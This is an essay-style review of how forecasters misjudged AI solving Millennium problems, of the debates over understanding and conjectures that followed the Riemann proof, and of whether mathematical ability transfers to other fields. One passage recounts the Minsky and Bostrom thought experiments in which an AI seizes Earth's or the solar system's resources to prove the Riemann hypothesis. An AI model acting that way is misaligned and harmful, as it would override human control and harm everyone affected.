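| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Perhaps a year and a half until his company solves a Millennium problem | OpenAI solved one after about 20 months |
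| July 2025 | Manifold bettors | 31% for a Millennium problem before 2030 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| 2025 | Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 20.4% by 2030, with official recognition | Two proofs, recognition pending |
| 2025 | Dan Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, with official recognition | Two proofs, recognition impossible before 2028 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | Median of December 2035 for an AI working independently, with journal publication | Navier–Stokes, September 2026, publication pending |
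| July 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | 20 November 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters quoted by Williams | 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, 20 November 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Terence Tao | Riemann hypothesis around 2050, by people and AI together | 20 November 2026 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | 20 November 2026 |

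### Why most of the forecasts were late

Some of these forecasts are better than they look because of how they define a solved problem. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Mayland cut his estimate for 2027 almost to zero because of this rule. He will almost certainly be right, even though AI has already helped to solve two Millennium problems. The 20.4% forecast for 2030 also includes time for journal and committee review, so it doesn't estimate what models would be able to do.

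The accuracy of Tao's guess also depends on its wording. Williams reports that he speculated a proof might come in 2050, while TechSpot reports that he predicted one *by* 2050, which a proof in 2026 would satisfy. Under either wording, he does not seem to have expected a proof within weeks. He made the guess after OpenAI's October theorem, which he called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years.

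The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was partly out of date because, as Mowshowitz points out, many forecasters don't keep updating their numbers. They probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Only 17 people had answered the question about an independent AI.

A single surprise doesn't refute a probability either, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But nearly all the misses in the table are in the same direction, as were those for MATH and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls an earlier finding that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH and two other benchmarks. These errors aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in models is behind all of them, but they still look like a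 bias rather than bad luck.

Mayland's interview suggests where the bias came from. He started from the history of the problems, which were about a century old on average and of which people had solved one. That history is a reasonable basis for predicting what mathematicians will do, but a poor one for predicting what a company can do with 10,000 agents working on a problem for four days, or with a model that did not exist when he made the forecast. Mayland partly anticipated this, warning that a problem that is extremely hard for people might be relatively easy for a machine, and said he had to keep his own sense of the difficulty from affecting his forecast too much.

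Many mathematicians also assumed that the hypothesis would need ideas that models couldn't supply. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) imagined AI producing a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of it, but called the prospect distant science fiction. The actual proof, three years later, matched his description almost exactly, except that it was 16 million lines longer. He added in a footnote that another AI might digest such a proof and explain it, which Sernau's shorter version and Rubinstein's guide have begun to do.

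Models were no better at this. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its main mistake, which it later acknowledged, was failing to consider why someone was asking.

### The forecasts that were not too late

Hassabis came closest on timing. He said at the beginning of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that it was working on Navier–Stokes. If those reports were correct, he had the right problem and was about two months early, but another company solved it first. Mayland gave Hassabis's remark more weight than anything else, which is largely why his 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

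It was reasonable to be wary of the remark, because the head of an AI company gains from optimism and other AI executives had announced breakthroughs that turned out to be results from old papers. But Hassabis knew what his company's unreleased systems could do, and most forecasters did not. People who dismissed the remark because he stood to gain from it ignored useful information about those systems.

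Timothy Gowers, who had no such inside knowledge, considered the possibility that AI could find only proofs that an expert could reconstruct from a few hints. In his comments in the paper by Alon and colleagues in May, he saw little reason to think this would still be true in two years, unless models were for some reason much worse than people at exploring possible ideas. Progress continued, as he expected, and the Riemann proof is hard to describe as one that an expert could reconstruct from a few hints. Gowers had looked at how the latest proof worked and asked what would prevent a longer one, which proved a better method than counting how many decades a problem had gone unsolved.

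Within a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but that the traders overreacted.

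## Understanding, new theories and new questions as criteria

By December 2026 hardly anyone doubted that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. Critics objected instead that AI had not given people understanding, built new theories or come up with good questions. Mathematicians had valued all three before the proof appeared, but had demanded them less consistently from each other.

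### Proofs that people can understand

In their December 2026 essay *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians want proofs they can grasp and share, and that a formal proof alone doesn't give them this. A proof normally lets readers believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check every step. Published proofs often leave gaps, and some contain small mistakes. The usual defence is that somebody could turn them into complete formal proofs, so many people regard a formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think AI should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal, because a formal proof can now be correct without teaching anybody anything.

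De Toffoli and Duede had already made this argument in *After Math*, published on 12 September 2026, four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which let people see why a theorem is true. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, since nobody could write an enormous one without first grasping its main ideas. They call an argument a genuine proof only if it is both, so on their view OpenAI had an answer but not yet a solution. The paper came out ten weeks before the Riemann proof, and Tymoczko had objected as early as 1979 to a proof too long for anyone to survey.

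The best reply starts from a definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. As Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If the list contains "A" and "if A, then B", it can continue with B. A proof can satisfy this definition even if nobody has read it.

De Toffoli and Duede seem right about what mathematicians want from a proof. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still solve the problem even if nobody understood it, and it would establish the hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis, so it would not be an empty triumph.

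Mathematicians have also accepted proofs by people that fall short of this standard. Tao told Patel in March that nobody had found a conceptually elegant proof of the four-colour theorem and perhaps nobody ever would, yet mathematicians count the problem as solved. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* recounts how they came to accept large computer proofs by asking for code that others could run, separate statements of the computed parts, and cross-checks. These measures mostly help show that a proof is correct, not why the theorem is true.

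A possible counterexample is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, which, according to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), only a handful of people can verify or understand. Most mathematicians have not accepted it, but they also doubt that it is correct, so the case doesn't show how they would treat an obscure proof that they knew to be right.

For now, the complaint about the Riemann proof is accurate. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard says, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The unpublished version in ordinary language would not help much because it is so long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge called his earlier figure of over 250,000 a joke.

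The complaint may soon be inaccurate. In the March interview, Tao was not very worried about an incomprehensible proof of the hypothesis, because people could study each lemma separately, remove what they didn't need and have other AIs rewrite the rest. Sernau's version, less than a hundredth as long as the original, is a start. To test understanding, specialists could read an explanation of the proof and then try its method on a problem the proof doesn't cover. If they succeeded, it would hardly matter whether a person or a model had written the explanation.

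Machines fail some versions of this criterion by definition. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematics and understanding its product, and specifies that "understanding" always means human understanding. That may be a good argument for funding mathematicians, but such a criterion can't measure what machines can do.

### What Thurston was defending

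Critics who treat understanding as a criterion often cite William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. In a passage that Collas quotes, he compared measuring progress in theorems to printing the first 10,000 primes.

Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who in 1993 had criticized mathematicians for announcing results without complete proofs. One of their examples was his theorem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work. His proof left out details but offered a great deal of insight, while the Riemann proof contains every detail and has so far offered little insight. His view of what mathematics is for applies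 to both proofs, but that doesn't mean he would have called a complete formal proof empty.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's vision but said he had steered the discussion away from key issues, including "truth in advertising" and the written record of proofs. The demand for understanding is thus more than thirty years old, and mathematicians disagreed even then about how much weight to give it relative to reliability.

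### New theories

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author sorted AI's mathematical results into two kinds, counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. They wrote that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but they expected this to change and guessed "sooner rather than later". Because they stated the criterion before AI had met it and predicted that AI would, they can't easily be accused of evasion.

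Their criterion is stricter than the one Tao gave in March for the Riemann hypothesis. A proof could also meet Tao's criterion by making a new connection between distant areas. In the announcement that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, Alpöge describes combining "two quite different ideas", one of them "new and shocking". If other experts agree that this combination is such a connection, the proof meets Tao's criterion.

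Most human mathematicians have successful careers without ever building a new theory or framework. In the reactions to OpenAI's October release that Proofs and Prompts collected, Roman Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they skilfully apply again and again.

The profession has not always rewarded mathematicians for finding new definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once he had replaced a standard set of axioms with a slightly more general one. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem ought to be true, and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Bessis never submitted that paper to a journal. He used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that proof, published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, made his reputation. Although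 he did both, he calls the person who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

Bessis writes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn "zero points", explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He exaggerates a little, since a paper he never submitted has been cited dozens of times and a 700-page book uses its language. But he wrote this in April 2026, before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, so he was not devaluing theorems because AI had just proved some famous ones.

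A new theory would be hard to recognise in a Lean file. Patel pointed out that Descartes' idea of describing geometry with numbers might appear as an ordinary function from numbers to numbers. Tao replied that an expert can go through the lemmas one at a time and notice an unfamiliar one that much of the proof depends on. Another test, which mathematicians also apply to human theories and which usually takes years, is whether they adopt a model's definitions for problems the model was never given.

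Collas thinks machines lack the ability to choose definitions, but he knows of nothing that would stop a system from proposing its own. If one does, he argues, somebody will still have to recognise which definitions are good. This is true, but recognising good definitions would be a different criterion from the one he applied in August.

### Questions worth asking

On 26 November, six days after Alpöge's announcement, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, and that this was why no AI had independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) replied in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that the moving of goalposts had never been so "intense and frantic".

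The timing looks bad, but Häggström doesn't report what his colleague had asked for earlier. Other people had been asking for good questions for years, and the subtitle of *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (July 2026) refers to AI's quest for the next Riemann hypothesis.

| Date | Source | What it asked for or pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Burkhead, on a mailing list | Somebody had given EQP its conjecture |
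| 2024 | The Birch Test | A precise conjecture, found without human help, that is worth working on |
| June 2026 | The organisers of First Proof | Good conjectures and definitions matter at least as much as proofs |
| July 2026 | *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* | Systems that aim at "high taste" problems |
| 8 October 2026 | Nicholas Williams, in Proofs and Prompts | Mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be |
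| 26 November 2026 | Häggström's colleague | A question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis |

Häggström argues that the absence of famous questions posed by AI tells us almost nothing about whether AI can ask good ones, which is a stronger objection than the charge of goalpost-moving. Mathematicians take years to decide that a question is important, and the best models have been able to do independent research for less than a year. Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and Hilbert put it on his famous list of problems in 1900. If a model had posed an equally good question last spring, that question would not be famous yet. Very few people have posed a question of that standing either.

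A less demanding version of the criterion is more useful. Tao's example of a great conjecture is one that Carl Friedrich Gauss made after counting primes in long tables. Gauss guessed that there are about x/log x primes below x, where log is the natural logarithm. The formula gives 145 primes below a thousand, 14% fewer than the true 168, and about 72,400 below a million, 8% fewer than the true 78,498. Nobody proved until 1896 that the percentage error shrinks to zero, but the conjecture was already useful because it suggested treating the primes as if they were scattered at random.

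Producing open questions in bulk is easy. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A program can replace the 2 with 4, 6, 8 and so on, and each new question will be precise and hard but add little. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* describes a 2025 system by Onda and colleagues that generates many conjectures in Lean and filters out faulty and trivial ones. Such filters can't identify which of the remaining questions deserve attention.

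*PatternMiner* (November 2026) describes a more selective approach. A language model designs an experiment and trains a small neural network on one narrow mathematical task. It then examines how the small network gets its answers and combines what it finds with its own knowledge of mathematics to propose a conjecture. It uses any counterexamples to revise the conjecture and as training data for the next small network. It can also attempt a proof at any point.

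The researchers think good questions will become the scarce resource as proofs become plentiful. This is happening quickly enough to affect their own work. After they submitted their paper, OpenAI settled a conjecture, which made one of PatternMiner's results redundant. *MECA* (2026) presents another agent for constructing well-specified, valuable conjectures. Neither system has posed anything comparable to Gauss's conjecture, as far as anyone can tell this early.

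Tao said in March that mathematicians have to rely on experts and the test of time to judge a conjecture. A fair test of a model's conjectures could use both. Researchers could mix them with conjectures from recent human papers, hide where each came from, and ask specialists which ones they would spend a month on. After five years, the researchers could check which ones had led to further work, instead of waiting forty years for a model's question to become famous.

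### Were the October problems important?

Some people also played down the October results in their own areas by calling the solved problems "not so important", according to Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, in the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts. Wu doesn't name these people, so we can't compare this with what they had said earlier.

The claim is hard to defend for group theory, the study of symmetry. Wu recognised almost all of the field's major open problems on the list, and Henry Wilton counted more than ten problems on it that he cared a lot about. Survey articles and grant applications from before October could settle the question for other fields. Someone who called a problem minor in 2020 can fairly say the same now, but someone who spent ten years calling it central should explain the change, especially since experiments suggest that news about AI shifts what people value.

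Others did not doubt that the results were important but disagreed about what to do next. Tim Santens had thought OpenAI's weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Nicholas Williams wrote that human understanding must always be the end goal, but that the era in which solving problems distinguished mathematicians from other people was ending. Sauer warned colleagues that retreating to whatever currently seems human about mathematics would leave them with a shrinking role. In March, Klowden and Tao had called this kind of retreat a "god of the gaps" philosophy, after the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained.

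Wilton objected to the speed of the release. He sees open problems as a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Thurston's early career is a human precedent. According to Collas, he solved so many problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". Thurston thought there was plenty left to discover, but people no longer wanted to look for it. The worry that AI could have the same effect is serious, though it also implies that the problems were worth solving.

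### What the profession rewarded

Bessis's unwritten rules help explain why AI's theorems alarm young mathematicians in particular. Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, reports on three MIT graduate students' survey of graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. The survey received 268 answers, nearly all before OpenAI's October release. About 70% of respondents said they were now less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

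Many of them use AI reluctantly. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half of those who use it for research dislike doing so, yet over 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, often because they fear falling behind in the race to publish.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Still, these fears make most sense if jobs depend on proving theorems. If hiring committees had mainly rewarded understanding, a machine that produces unreadable proofs would threaten a young mathematician's career much less. This weakens the defence that critics are only applying the profession's long-standing criteria. Those criteria were in print, but Bessis and the survey both suggest that hiring depended on proving theorems instead.

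The day before the October release, the logician Jeremy Avigad wrote that the published responses to AI were generally positive. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) objected to a narrow view of what mathematicians do. But a broader view will help young researchers only if employers adopt it too.

### Authorship, openness and journals

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) tries to write down rules that mathematicians had mostly taken for granted. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and a smaller group published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed. The Next Web quotes one supporter, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, as saying that he thinks about mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as much as he can.

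The declaration asks authors to disclose the tools and computing they used and to actively look for the earlier work their results depend on. People must take responsibility for correctness, and automated systems must not receive credit. Results should appear in peer-reviewed outlets, and press releases and blog posts should only supplement them. Understanding an argument should not require proprietary knowledge or equipment. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that commercial interest was making people "retreat behind closed doors" over AI proofs (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*).

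These rules are standards for conduct rather than tests of what a model can do, because a paper can break all of them and still contain a correct proof. Mathematicians hold each other to some of them. Collas cites the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should not announce a theorem unless they can promptly provide full details. Alpöge arguably complied, since his Lean files contain every step, although hardly anyone could learn the argument from them.

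The rule on authorship is harder to apply. Wilton complained that OpenAI's refusal to name authors implied that mathematics was no longer a human activity. But if a model produced the core of a proof, naming a human author exaggerates that person's part, and without a named author, readers have no one to question. A paper could avoid both problems by naming someone who vouches for the result without claiming to have discovered it.

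According to the declaration, many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use. It suggests that mathematical organisations might also require a human description of the central arguments and, where appropriate, a formal proof. In the 1950s, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* refused a paper that listed the Logic Theorist as an author, and a journal that follows the declaration would also refuse a paper that lists a program as an author.

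Journals have had little chance to apply such policies to the most famous results. Wilton noted in October that OpenAI does not submit its results to journals, and Alpöge has not yet written a paper for them to referee. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which normally requires journal publication, is undecided about the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

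## What mathematical success shows about other abilities

Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion and do little else. A model that proves famous theorems might also be poor at most other things. We can only find out by testing it on them, though how developers trained it gives some idea of what to expect.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, the training that improved models' mathematics, rewards answers that pass an automatic check, so developers can use it in any subject where answers can be checked this way. In programming, the check can be a set of tests that the code must pass, and in AI research it can be a measurement of how well a newly trained model performs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in hard mathematics and software engineering.

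So the method works in two subjects when developers apply it to both. It is a stronger claim that training a model in mathematics makes it better at tasks it was not trained on. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by examining more than 20 open models that developers had trained further for reasoning. They found that for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects.

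They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how a model learns its mathematics. But the model was small by 2026 standards, and companies train their best models on many subjects at once, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of those models' programming skill comes from mathematics.

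### Was the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much larger conclusion from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that it was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90%, but the same process may be able to reach that level.

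Yudkowsky doesn't say in his post who had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. Its two best-known appearances in writing about AI risk illustrate what a very powerful machine might do in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal. Marvin Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material for the same purpose. In both stories the danger comes before any proof, and neither writer presents a proof as a sign of danger. Alpöge and Claude's proof did not require taking over resources in this way.

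The clearest dated warning sign from mathematics is an olympiad gold medal, which Paul Christiano said in 2022 would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI. Forecasters had also asked when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a predicted date doesn't show what a proof would mean. Others may well have used the hypothesis as Yudkowsky remembers, but without names and dates we can't treat it as a prior criterion.

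His better argument doesn't depend on this history. After earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had singled it out long before anyone knew what AI would be good at. Some selection remains, though, because OpenAI had set agents to work on every open Millennium problem in September, and some, such as P versus NP, are still open.

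### Patel's change of mind

Yudkowsky's prediction about AI research doesn't depend on whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a warning sign, and Dwarkesh Patel had reached a similar view a week before the proof. In early 2025 Patel asked why models that had memorised so much had never connected two facts to make a discovery. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

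Patel concedes that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

He also thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture partly because it may lead to new theory, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, one of its main parts. A system that persistently tries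 combinations of known ideas might find such designs sooner.

Patel also cites evidence from long, real-world work inside AI companies. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

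The METR finding is the most useful of these because it comes from outsiders and concerns results. A company can decide for itself what counts as "leading" work, and spending more on agents doesn't show that the agents achieved more. But METR's conclusion covers only well-scoped tasks, the kind most like mathematics problems.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office jobs. He predicts that AI will first become very good at AI research, and that this research will then supply the missing abilities. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence for the first step, but much weaker evidence for the second.

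### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the second step will follow so quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's main reason concerns a feedback loop sometimes called the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI finds ways to use that supply more efficiently, which produces still better AI, until perhaps ten years of progress have happened in six months. He thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to make this likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more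 likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that most current limitations will then disappear quickly.

Mathematical proofs can be quicker to check than AI training methods, which supports Erdil's view. An independent kernel checked the Riemann proof in less than half an hour. To learn whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Ten thousand agents can produce ideas much faster than a fixed supply of computers can test them. Patel is right that researchers can check a training method without understanding it, but each check may require a lot of computing.

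Still, 20% is a high probability for an event this large, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that people need a plan in either case. Although Erdil does not expect superintelligence soon, he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Both predictions concern abilities far from mathematics, and we can check them in 2027.

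### Is mathematics a special case?

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) thinks the mathematical results imply little about the rest of science. He compares mathematics to chess. Both follow formal rules, so both were always going to suit machines that are good at applying rules step by step. Other sciences depend on experiments, whose results nobody can derive from axioms. Scientists also have to encounter planets, living things and societies before they know what there is to explain.

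The claim about rules doesn't explain why machines took so long to succeed at mathematics. Mathematics already had formal rules in 1957, yet machines proved very few important theorems in the next 60 years. The rules let a computer check a proof, but they don't determine which of the many permitted steps will lead to one. Few people were saying in 2023 that language models were sure to succeed at mathematics, and the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year expected AI to succeed at many other tasks first.

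Frank's point about experiments is stronger. A mathematician can work entirely in text, which is also what language models learn from, but a chemist has to make a new catalyst to find out whether it works. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty outside mathematics and programming. A model can attempt a proof a thousand times overnight, but nobody can restart a business negotiation that many times to see which approach succeeds. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, also discussed why real-world tasks don't fit this kind of training.

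### Fifty calculations in physics

Theoretical physics is a good place to look for transfer of mathematical ability, because it uses mathematics to describe the physical world. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 research calculations whose answers were unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Each agent worked without hints, once with web search and once without.

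| Model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the right paper, change its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer. With web search, its average cost was under $3 per problem.

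Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it.

Most of the models scored about the same without web search, though many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the scores, because the answers were unpublished and the solver had to adapt the formulas. However, some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked.

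This is good evidence that ability extends beyond pure mathematics, but not very far. The problems are text with a checkable answer, and solving each one means extending a known result with known techniques. Before physicists can do such a calculation, they must build a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues report that agents are not yet good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and that agents asked for new problems dwell on details people find dull. They can't quantify these impressions, but they also note that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

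*PHYRD* (2026) comes somewhat closer to research. It tests whether models can reproduce 63 published derivations and, in 43 other problems, work out what happens under changed conditions. The remaining failures include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and algebra errors. Referees for First Proof had found a similar weakness in proofs that covered the hardest step too briefly.

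### Questions that people find easy

Models still make mistakes on questions that most people would find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

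The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related questions.

Some of that fall is arithmetic. A person who is right 97% of the time would also get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed, so they are not a random sample, and we can't conclude that the best models fail 3% of all easy questions.

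Even small error rates matter in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about one time in five. In mathematics this does little harm, since Lean rejects a faulty step and the agent can try again. An agent that books travel or runs an office may get no such warning, in which case its success at proofs is a poor guide to how far we can trust it with other work.

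Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on a much larger set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. These results fit the view that models are strongest when all the material is text.

### Moravec's observation

The demand that AI do things people find easy is old, though it can look like moving the goalposts when it comes just after a model has proved the Riemann hypothesis. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's abilities to perceive and move. He argued that our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, so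 we see and move without noticing how difficult it is, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

Calls for reliability also came before the famous proofs. In February 2025, five months before AI reached a gold-medal score at the olympiad, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* described revised versions of existing tests, ranging from single arithmetic operations to school mathematics. The researchers looked for the hardest test on which each model could score 100%.

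So critics who ask for perception and reliability are using criteria that already existed. But Moravec's observation doesn't justify playing down the theorems, because it suggests that machines would master mathematics before they could reliably count everyday objects.

### Mitchell on measuring machine cognition

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring what machines can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it works in ways that human minds don't. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies can't explain their answers, so psychologists have to vary the task slightly and see how the babies' behaviour changes.

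The podcast also mentions Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Many people were convinced, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people made when the taps reached the right number.

This story doesn't undermine the Riemann result, because a correct proof is correct however the model found it. But people may infer from such a success that a model has a general ability when it relied on memory or on an expert's guidance. For example, Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting for their proof. Pfungst used the same kind of control as Chandra and colleagues, who removed web search, and Kelly and colleagues, who asked slightly different versions of one question. Researchers could apply such controls to mathematical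 research by giving a model similar problems with and without an expert's help.

### A fixed measure for limiting AI

Governments and companies that want to limit AI need a measure that people can't easily reinterpret later. Mathematics tests have served this purpose poorly. If a government in 2024 had tied a rule to a 90% score on FrontierMath, companies could have argued in 2026 over which version counted, after Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the test's problems.

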